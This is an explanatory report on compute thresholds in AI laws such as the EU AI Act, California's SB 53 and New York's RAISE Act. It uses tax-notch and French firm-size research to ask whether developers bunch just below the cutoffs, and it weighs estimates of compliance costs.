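# Bunching and Gaming Below the Thresholds of Tiered AI Regulation

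## Which AI rules have cutoffs, and what changes when one is crossed?

Many regulations begin to apply, or become stricter, when a number such as a firm's staff or revenue passes a threshold, or cutoff. A tiered regime has several thresholds, and a firm or product takes on more duties as it crosses each one. Thresholds often lead to what economists call bunching, in which more firms or products sit just on the less regulated side of a threshold than would without the rule. If a duty starts at 50 employees, and a country has far more firms with 49 employees than with 51, the firms have probably bunched.

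Since 2023, governments have written thresholds into rules on artificial intelligence too, most of them based on computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whether developers have a reason to stay below a threshold depends on what it measures and what they must do after crossing it.

### How developers train a model, and how they count the computation

A language model is a very large set of numerical values, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the developer feeds the model a vast body of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on selected examples or with rewards for good answers, to shape its behaviour or add a skill. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs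 of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability for much less computation. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and does not change the parameters.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, reports on its methods page, *Estimation*, that large clusters typically run at 30 to 50% of peak speed, so the same job would take two to three times as long in practice.

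Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent estimate, because a simple formula works for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains where the six comes from. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total.

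Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens). On the same text, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 10^25 FLOP, and one with a trillion parameters about 10^26. These are the three figures that matter most in AI law. Seventeen trillion tokens is a realistic amount, since *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives a total of 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models.

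Two refinements to the formula matter near a cutoff. Some models, called "mixtures of experts", use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only those active parameters, so a developer can make such a model much bigger without adding much to its training compute. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems and rewards the successes, takes more compute per token than the formula implies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual six operations per parameter for each token, plus those needed to generate the answers and to score them with a second copy of the model. The total is roughly ten if the developer trains on each answer once.

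The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying chip time by peak speed and by the share of that speed actually used. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days, Epoch AI calculates 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Outsiders often have to guess one of these inputs. Epoch AI's best-documented entries have an error margin of a factor of three either way, and its speculative ones, including GPT-4, a factor of about 31. An outsider who estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model therefore cannot tell whether it is above or below 10^25, while the developer knows its own figure far more precisely.

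### The cutoffs and their duties

| Rule | Cutoff | What a developer must do after crossing | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Keep technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
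| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | All of the above, and: notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against attack | Same |
| EU AI Act, downstream modifier | A change that takes more than one third of the original model's training compute (indicative) | Take on the duties of a provider | Same |
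| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic information on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53, large developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million a year | Also publish and follow a safety framework; run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | Same |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report on each model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
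| New York, RAISE Act, large developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million a year | Also register with the state; publish a safety framework | Same; registration is open |

The European thresholds differ in legal weight. The AI Act puts its main duties on the provider, the person or body that places a model on the EU market under its own name. It defines a general-purpose AI model only in words, as one able to do a wide range of tasks. The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and a model's actual abilities can override it. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose because it does only one narrow task, while an unusually versatile model does count even if it was trained with less than 10^23. The Commission changed the number after a public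 consultation because it had decided that the smaller models among its reference examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

The 10^25 threshold, by contrast, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this tier. Releasing a model as open source exempts its provider from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

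The one-third rule is again the Commission's interpretation of the Act. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes it as an indicator of whether someone has changed another developer's model enough to become a provider too. Providers can dispute the guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

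The EU has since amended the Act, apparently without changing these tiers. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. That regulation rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to it.

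California and New York set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward that total and covers models that a developer uses only internally. New York's law follows it closely. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect in January, though the opening of the state's registration portal on 10 November 2026 led some outlets to write as if it already applied. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

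Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on large AI developers that starts to apply in 2027, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit of safety practices by an independent third party, as Edinger (2026) described before the signing in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. An annual audit is a heavier and more regular burden than publishing a document, so it could make crossing into the regulated group more burdensome.

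The duties that come with crossing a compute threshold depend on the developer's revenue and where it sells. A company with billions in revenue that trains its first model above 10^26 FLOP takes on all of California's duties at once. A start-up that trains the same model has only the publication and reporting duties at first, and takes on the rest if its revenue grows. A model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below all of these American compute thresholds but well inside Europe's upper tier. A developer that sells in both markets therefore avoids no European duties by staying under 10^26.

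The federal government currently has no compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary pre-release review for models that exceed a threshold on classified tests of hacking ability. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts US companies' models whose parameters anyone can download.

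### Rules that lapsed or never took effect

The 10^26 figure is older than the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the trained model's parameters from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

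California's SB 1047 would have applied to models above the same threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a spending test, defining a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute. The governor and the legislature then agreed to replace the spending test with a revenue test like California's.

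### Why legislators chose compute

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, so a government can require notice or precautions before the model exists. Test scores and user numbers are available only later.

Compute also tracks ability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pre-training compute and a model's prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute takes little work to calculate, that cloud companies can confirm it without learning a developer's secrets, and that it rises with the cost of training, which keeps small firms out of the strictest tier. The European Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so the law needs one threshold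 instead of two.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and want to use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it over time. But cheaper chips and better algorithms also bring smaller firms above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship between compute and capability changes gradually and that her critique misjudges the purpose of a first filter.

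They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is comparable to the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Developers above a threshold can use the same improvements, so the ranking of models may hold up well enough, but it is much less certain how capable models just below the threshold are in absolute terms.

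Heim and Koessler also count resistance to circumvention among the merits of compute. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model. This is a fair point about undertraining, where the developer plans a smaller run or stops one early to stay below the cutoff. It is less convincing for the other ways of staying under. A developer can split the work into several runs or models, each below the cutoff. It can distill a stronger model or start from parameters that someone else has already trained. A firm that adapts an existing model can keep each modification small enough that it never becomes a provider. Undertraining gives up capability, which is roughly the trade a legislator would accept, but the other methods may give up very little. Where they work, the cutoff misses models it was meant to cover.

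## Why would a developer stop just short of a cutoff?

A lab that trains a smaller model than it wanted gets a weaker product, so it will do this only if crossing the cutoff would leave it worse off. Economists developed the tools for analyzing this tradeoff by studying income taxes, where they have millions of tax returns as data.

### The economics of a notch

Most income taxes have kinks, where a higher rate applies only to earnings above a certain point, so a small raise still leaves a person better off. At a notch, the total bill jumps. *Buenas Notches*, a paper on tax design, gives the example of an $8,000 credit that the US government offered to first-time home buyers in 2009. A single buyer could earn up to $75,000 and still qualify, but one more dollar of income meant losing the whole credit. Congress replaced the notch with a gradual phase-out when it extended the credit in 2010.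 Compute thresholds in AI law are also notches. Increasing a model's training compute from 0.99 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP normally takes its developer from having none of the EU's systemic-risk duties to having all of them.

Kinks cause surprisingly little bunching. Saez (1999), *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, showed that in theory the amount of bunching at a kink is proportional to how strongly people adjust their income to the tax rate. The published version, Saez (2010), found clear bunching in US tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. It also found some bunching where income tax starts, and none at any other kink.

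Pakistan's income tax, by contrast, had notches, because it taxed a person's whole income at one rate, and that rate rose at each bracket. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used the records of everyone who filed personal income tax there from 2006 to 2008. In a simplified case, the rate goes from 5% to 6% at 100,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 95,000, and would have to earn about 101,064 to keep the same amount above the cutoff. Anyone who earns between those two figures takes home less than someone who earns exactly 100,000. Economists call this band "strictly dominated" because nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust their income freely would choose to be in it.

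Some people who would otherwise earn more than that band also move down to the cutoff. Someone who would otherwise earn 103,000 rupees keeps 1,820 more than at the cutoff, but has to earn 3,000 more to get it, and may decide that the extra work isn't worth it. The more a person would have earned without the notch, the less attractive it is to drop back to the cutoff. The person who is exactly indifferent between the two is the marginal buncher. If everyone has similar preferences, everyone between the cutoff and the marginal buncher's original income moves down to the cutoff, which leaves a pile of people there and a gap above it.

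The size of the pile shows how far the marginal buncher moved:

excess at the cutoff ≈ people per rupee of income without the notch × distance the marginal buncher moved

If there would normally be 50 people in every 100-rupee step and the cutoff has 1,000 extra, the marginal buncher came down from about 2,000 rupees above it. Kleven and Waseem know how much the tax jumps, so they can use this distance to estimate how readily people change their income. With a regulation, researchers usually work in the other direction and estimate the burden of the rule from the bunching. The marginal firm is indifferent between staying small and complying, so what it loses by staying small equals what it would pay to avoid the rule. Researchers therefore need to know how much a firm loses by staying small before they can estimate the burden.

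Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below every notch among the self-employed, and less among wage earners. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead, and the bunching at the old notches disappeared, which is good evidence that the notches had caused it. But while the notches applied, about 90% of the wage earners in the dominated bands, where earning less would have left them with more after tax, stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Some didn't know about the notch, and others couldn't easily change their income. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without these frictions, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. The final version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), concludes that notches are inefficient because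 they cause large responses even from people who adjust little to ordinary tax changes.

AI developers probably face less friction than Pakistani wage earners. There are few of them near the top thresholds, they have lawyers, and they can calculate training compute before a run begins. But the rules are new, and Pakistanis who had filed taxes before were less likely to end up in a dominated band. So any bunching by AI developers might grow as firms get used to the law.

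### Estimating what would be there without the rule

To measure an excess, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual distribution, which is how many people or firms would be at each size if the rule didn't exist. Kleven and Waseem count the people in income bins 100 rupees wide and leave out the range around the cutoff that the notch has visibly distorted. They fit a polynomial to the remaining bins and extend the curve across the gap. Bunching is the number of people beyond what the curve predicts just below the cutoff, and missing mass is the shortfall just above it. In the dominated band, the actual count divided by the predicted count gives the share of people who didn't respond.

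The curve, and therefore the answer, can change if a researcher excludes a wider range or fits a more flexible polynomial, so Kleven and Waseem look for settings that give a believable curve and then check how much the results change with other settings. People also like to report round incomes, and legislators like round cutoffs, so some of the bunching at a cutoff may have nothing to do with the rule. Kleven and Waseem had to correct for this in their study of Pakistan.

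The method also assumes that the rule doesn't affect sizes far from the cutoff. This can fail when firms face the same notch every year, because a firm that holds back its growth today may also be smaller five years from now. There are then too few firms well above the cutoff, where the researcher fits the curve. Some firms may also leave the market altogether. An AI developer that keeps a large model out of Europe adds to the missing mass above 10^25 FLOP but not to the pile below it.

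These problems are worse for AI models than for taxpayers. There are few large models, and the counterfactual distribution keeps changing because developers train bigger ones each year.

*Bunching*, Kleven's 2016 review of the field, links the spread of bunching methods to better access to administrative data. Regulators have nothing comparable for training runs, and outside estimates of compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

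### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab would choose to train a model with C* FLOP if there were no rule, and that the cutoff T is lower than C*. Assume that stopping at T costs the lab

a · (ln(C*/T))²

where a is a sum of money that reflects how much the lab values scale. The logarithm is there because capability tends to rise with each multiplication of compute rather than with each added operation. Squaring it makes small cuts almost free and deep cuts very expensive. This is reasonable close to C*, because at its preferred size the lab has already reached the point where a little more compute barely pays for itself.

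Let a be $50 million. The lab stops at T if the loss is smaller than the cost of compliance.

| Compute the lab prefers | Loss from stopping at T | If compliance costs $2 million | If compliance costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | $0.5 million | Stops | Stops |
| 1.5T | $8 million | Crosses | Stops |
| 3T | $60 million | Crosses | Crosses |
| 50T | $765 million | Crosses | Crosses |

The marginal lab would lose as much by stopping at the cutoff as it would spend on compliance. If compliance costs $2 million, that lab wants 1.22T, and every lab that wants more than the cutoff but less than 1.22T stops at the cutoff. If compliance costs $20 million, the marginal lab wants 1.88T. A lab that wants 50T would lose about $765 million by stopping, so no plausible compliance cost would make it stop.

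How much compute a developer will give up to stay below the threshold depends on the ratio of compliance cost to a. If a is $1 billion, because the lab is competing to have the best model in the world, a $2 million cost holds back only labs that would otherwise use up to 1.05T, and a $20 million cost only those that would use up to 1.15T. A small developer with little to gain from scale may give up much more compute to avoid the same cost.

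Bunching would also be hard to see. Suppose that without the rule there would be 20 models in each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If *a* is $50 million, a cost of $2 million would move about two of them to just below the cutoff, and a cost of $20 million would move five or six. A researcher who counted six extra models still couldn't tell whether the rule cost $20 million and the labs' *a* was $50 million, or the rule cost $2 million and their *a* was $5 million.

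### How much does crossing cost?

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit, calculated what a draft of the AI Act would cost a developer for each model:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
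| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the compliance cost less than doubles, so it is close to the lump sum that the theory of notches assumes. At 10^25 FLOP, about half of the compliance cost pays for five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months, and most of the rest pays for documentation and quality management. In the worked example, a compliance cost of about $1 million would lead labs that want up to roughly 1.15T of compute to stay below the cutoff.

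The percentages are less reliable than the sums. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a lab can use the same chips for many models, which makes compliance look cheaper. The Future Society also used the memo to argue for stricter rules. It priced the European Parliament's draft Article 28b of June 2023, the most burdensome version then under negotiation, rather than the Act as passed. It called the result an upper bound, but included no extra spending on protecting the model from attack, which the final Act requires above 10^25 FLOP. Some of the documentation it priced is now due from 10^23 FLOP, so that cost isn't part of the jump at 10^25.

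People discussing the Act often cite larger figures, including a cost of up to €400,000 for one product and an overhead of up to 17% on development. These come from work on the Act's high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are subject to separate duties. Applying the 17% overhead to a €234 million model would give €40 million, about forty times The Future Society's estimate, but there is no good reason to do so. The one overlap is that The Future Society took its figure for quality management, about €330,000, from the Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk systems.

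The evidence on American costs is thinner. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under the Biden order that President Trump later rescinded. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the department's estimate that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about $33,000 at the lawyers' wage of $100.61 an hour that California used in a similar assessment. Industry groups called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year, but the basis for that range isn't clear. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and they estimated 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart is sceptical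 of official estimates in general, and cites a government audit that found one was more than 12 million hours too high.

Even the highest of these figures is small next to the cost of a frontier training run, and compliance costs may fall. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the legal research group LawAI, argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper. It proposes that a rule take effect only once AI tools can do the work of complying with it. Developers would have little reason to stay below a threshold if the duties above it cost almost nothing.

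### Delay, disclosure and liability

Costs outside the compliance budget, such as sales lost to delay, could be larger than those in it. The Future Society assumes that an external evaluation takes one month, or three for cutting-edge models, and that half of all models at 10^25 FLOP fail the first evaluation and need a second. It counts the wages for this work but not the sales a developer loses while it waits. If each month of delay costs a lab $10 million, a two-month delay would make the worked example's $2 million case more expensive than its $20 million case. However, the EU and California don't make developers wait for a regulator's approval, and a lab can do much of the testing while it finishes other work on the model.

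Disclosure can help competitors or embarrass the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model covering its capabilities, intended uses and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have kept reports confidential but required more information, including training planned for the next six months and tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A company that dropped back below the criteria would still have had to file seven more quarterly reports saying that nothing had changed.

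Penalties are another reason to stay below the threshold. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the EU can order a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. A provider below 10^25 FLOP can be fined too, but one above it has more duties to breach. This added risk grows with the size of the company, unlike the cost of paperwork, so a large, cautious firm has more reason to stay below than The Future Society's figures suggest. Some customers may prefer a supplier that has been through the process, which may partly offset this incentive. The Future Society mentions that benefit but doesn't estimate its value.

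### Shrinking, misreporting and relabelling

A cluster of firms just below a cutoff doesn't show how they got there. In a real response, a firm stays smaller, as a lab does when it undertrains a model. In a reporting response, it reports a lower number but changes nothing else. A lab could do this by choosing the assumption that gives the lowest figure for each uncertain part of its compute estimate. A firm can also relabel, doing the same work under a category with lighter requirements.

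Tax studies have found evidence of all three responses: real changes in income, misreporting and relabelling. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the bunching among self-employed Americans, who report their own income, so much of it may be misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that Pakistani wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, which are much harder to falsify. They estimate that about two-thirds of the response was real. They also found relabelling. Pakistan taxed people at the lower rates for wage earners if less than half their income came from self-employment, and a suspicious number had a self-employment share just under 50%.

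A lab that misreports or relabels ends up with a model that is as capable as before and has fewer safeguards. Lawyers call some of this conduct avoision, a cross between avoidance, which is legal, and evasion, which isn't. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the EU AI Act and set three tests. The conduct has to comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and make economic sense for the firm. They sort the possible strategies into three tiers, according to what the firm is trying to escape:

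| Tier | What the firm does | Example under the AI Act | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Gets out of the law altogether | Have a person outside the EU pass on a system's results, so that its output is arguably not used in the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification didn't cover |
| Exemptions | Fits itself into an exception | Present commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
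| Categories | Stays covered, but in a lighter category | Keep a model out of the systemic-risk tier | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck |

Compute thresholds belong to the last tier, where Yew and colleagues describe "FLOP-gaming". A developer might build a small model that performs as well as a large one, or distill a model below the threshold from one above it. They also suggest that a developer could spread training over many devices and then plausibly claim not to know the total compute. This seems the weakest of the three strategies, at least for an ordinary language model, because the total can be estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens, without records from the devices.

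Simply undertraining a model arguably fails their second test, since a weaker model is roughly what the law is meant to achieve. A small model that matches a large one is a harder case, because the lab may have made it small just to save money. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision of the Act had been documented when they wrote, before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Their taxonomy lists what firms could do, reasoning largely from other industries.

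### Is compute like firm size?

Most of what economists know about regulatory cutoffs comes from taxpayers and firms, such as French companies that stop at 49 employees. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in April 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute is different. Ball points out that US law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, but banks want to grow anyway. Compute is a cost, which businesses try to cut, so a compute threshold adds to an incentive that developers already have, whereas a size threshold works against one. Ball's example is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

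Compute differs from firm size mainly in how quickly efficiency improves. Employees are a cost too, and a French company with 49 staff would also like to do the same work with fewer people, but no company learns to do it with an eighteenth of its staff in a year.

Efficiency also may not lead to bunching. If better algorithms let a lab reach its goal with a tenth of the compute, its preferred model may fall far below the cutoff, and the lab would train that model even without a rule. Ball's argument implies more capable models anywhere below the line, which is a serious problem for a regulator but a different one from bunching. Efficiency adds to bunching only where it makes the last step down to the cutoff easier, which in the worked example means a lower value of a.

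Ball concedes that frontier developers aim for massive scale, and their spending supports this. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Developers became much more efficient over the same period and evidently put the savings into bigger models.

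Cutting the final run short would also be an odd way to save money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A lab that has spent that much learning how to train a model loses part of the benefit if it stops the final run early to save a million euros in compliance costs.

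A competitor that learns from the leader's results has much more reason than the leader to trim plans that fall slightly above a cutoff. Epoch AI notes that such a competitor could reproduce those results for a fraction of the original cost. It has less research spending to recoup and may not need the best model on the market.

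## Do firms really cluster below regulatory cutoffs?

The best-known case is France, where a firm takes on several new duties when it reaches 50 employees. Gourio and Roys (2013), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, counted the firms at each size from 40 to 59 employees, pooled over 1994 to 2000. They found 9,916 with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. People tend to round when they fill in forms, which would normally inflate the count at 50.

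In those years a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up and fund a works council, an elected body representing staff. It also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, and had to follow a more expensive procedure to dismiss ten or more people at once. Economists agree that far more firms report 49 employees than would be expected, but they disagree about how much the rules cost and whether those firms really have 49.

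### Two estimates from the same graph

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax data on all French firms, about 2.2 million a year, from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates come from manufacturers in 2000. Their model assumes that better managers run bigger firms. Without a size rule, the number of firms should then fall steadily with size along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The French line is straight until the mid-40s, bulges just below 50 employees, dips just above 50, and then continues at the same slope but lower down.

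If crossing 50 employees imposed a fixed cost, the line would show a bulge and a dip, but firms well above 50 would be about as common as before. A cost for each worker makes every firm above the threshold a bit smaller, which lowers the whole line above 50. Garicano and colleagues infer from that drop that the rules work like a 2.3% tax on the wages of everyone in a firm with 50 or more employees.

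A tax that large should produce a bigger bulge than the one in the data, so the model also includes a negative fixed cost, equal to about 94% of one worker's annual pay. Together, the tax and the fixed cost make the jump in costs at 50 workers fairly small, about a fifth of one salary a year (50 × 0.023 − 0.94 ≈ 0.21). The cost then grows with each additional worker.

The loss to the economy depends on how far wages can fall. If they can fall freely, workers bear much of the cost through lower pay, and the loss is 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of that is money and time spent on compliance, which Garicano and colleagues count as waste. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP. But France's high minimum wage and strong unions limit how far wages can fall. If they fall only 70% as far as they would in a free market, firms cut about 140,000 jobs and the loss rises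 to 3.4% of GDP. In the 2013 version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss with rigid wages at more than 5% of GDP.

Gourio and Roys asked why any firm would stop at 50 or 51 employees if having 50 costs more every year. They suspected that much of the burden comes only once, when a manager learns the rules, pays lawyers and sets up the committees. A firm that has been well above 50 has already paid this sunk cost, so it has less reason to avoid the threshold later. The data partly support this. Among all firms, 2.57 times as many have 47 to 49 employees as have 50 to 52, but the ratio is only 1.13 among firms that previously had more than 55.

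| | Garicano and colleagues | Gourio and Roys |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to match | The whole range from 10 to 1,000 employees | Mainly the counts from 40 to 59, for all firms and for those once above 55 |
| Cost of crossing | 2.3% of wages every year, less a fixed amount | About one year's average pay, once, plus 0.04% of wages every year |
| Loss from the rules | 1.3% of GDP with flexible wages, 3.4% with partly rigid wages | 0.27% of output with a fixed number of firms, 0.02–0.03% if that number can change |

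The sunk cost explains little of the difference. When Gourio and Roys fit a payroll tax alone, they still estimate it at only about 0.15%. They think the main reason is that Garicano and colleagues fit the whole size distribution. Firm sizes never follow a power law exactly, even in countries with no rule at 50 employees, so if France is short of large firms for some other reason, the estimated tax may include the effect of that shortage.

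The other big difference is wages. Gourio and Roys let them adjust, and they criticise an earlier draft by Garicano and colleagues in which wages couldn't fall. In that draft, a small tax destroys many jobs. If that were right, every French payroll tax should do the same, which Gourio and Roys find hard to believe when taxes on labour already exceed 40%.

Garicano and colleagues make a fair reply to the sunk-cost argument. Firms that had 50 or more employees at some time in the previous five years still cluster at 49, which they would have no reason to do if they had nothing left to pay. Gourio and Roys also find clustering among such firms, though less of it, and include a small annual tax in their model to account for it.

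The two teams agree much more closely on the harm near the cutoff. If wages are flexible, both find that France loses only a few hundredths of a percent of output because firms stay too small, or about a quarter of a percent if the number of firms can't change. The large figures depend on assumptions about French wages and on firms with far more than 50 employees, which don't bunch. Bunching below a cutoff is therefore weak evidence about how much a rule burdens the biggest firms it covers.

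Gourio and Roys also tried other thresholds in their model. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 employees brought only about a fifth of the benefit of abolishing the rules. Applying the rules to every firm lowered output by 2.5% and the number of firms by nearly 8%, compared with the existing cutoff. Even a cutoff that causes visible bunching may be much better than no exemption for small firms.

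### Do firms at 49 really have 49 employees?

Both teams relied mainly on the headcount that employers report on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated the same headcount from social security records, in which employers list each worker's pay and dates of employment. The peak at 49 and the lasting drop above 50 both disappear in these records. According to IPP (2022), a policy brief on the same evidence, two researchers had noticed a mismatch between the sources in 2010 but couldn't fully explain it.

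Many firms are careless about the numbers they declare. Even at 30 or 40 employees, where a firm gains nothing by lying, about half of firms declare fewer workers than the records show, and only 10 to 20% get the number exactly right. Near the threshold, the share of firms that declare too few workers rises to about 70%.

The size of the errors is better evidence of intent. Firms that really have 50 workers are unusually likely to leave out exactly one. Those with 51 tend to leave out two, and those with 52 three, which brings each of them to 49. The pattern is fainter but still visible in firms more than 20 workers over the threshold. If the social security records were just noisy, there should be a matching pattern below the threshold, with firms of 48 often declaring one worker too many. Askenazy and colleagues checked for this and found no such pattern.

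Firms get away with this because the tax office generally doesn't use the headcount to calculate tax and so doesn't check it. Labour inspectors look for undeclared workers, and these workers are all declared to social security. The number on the tax return still matters because firms also file it with the commercial courts, which make it public. The law bases the works council and profit-sharing duties on full-time equivalents, but unions and employees can't see the hours and contracts they would need to calculate these, so the published headcount is probably the best signal they have.

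Among firms with a single site, the share that have a works council or have held an election for one jumps from about 25% to 60% when declared size reaches 50, but there is no jump when actual size reaches 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time-equivalent employees had not sent in an election report.

The count can be hard to settle even with all the records. In a case that reached France's highest civil court in 2017, workers claimed profit-sharing payments for 2005. The works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. For two other months, they got 50.00 against 49.67 and 50.14 against 49.33. The court accepted the higher figures.

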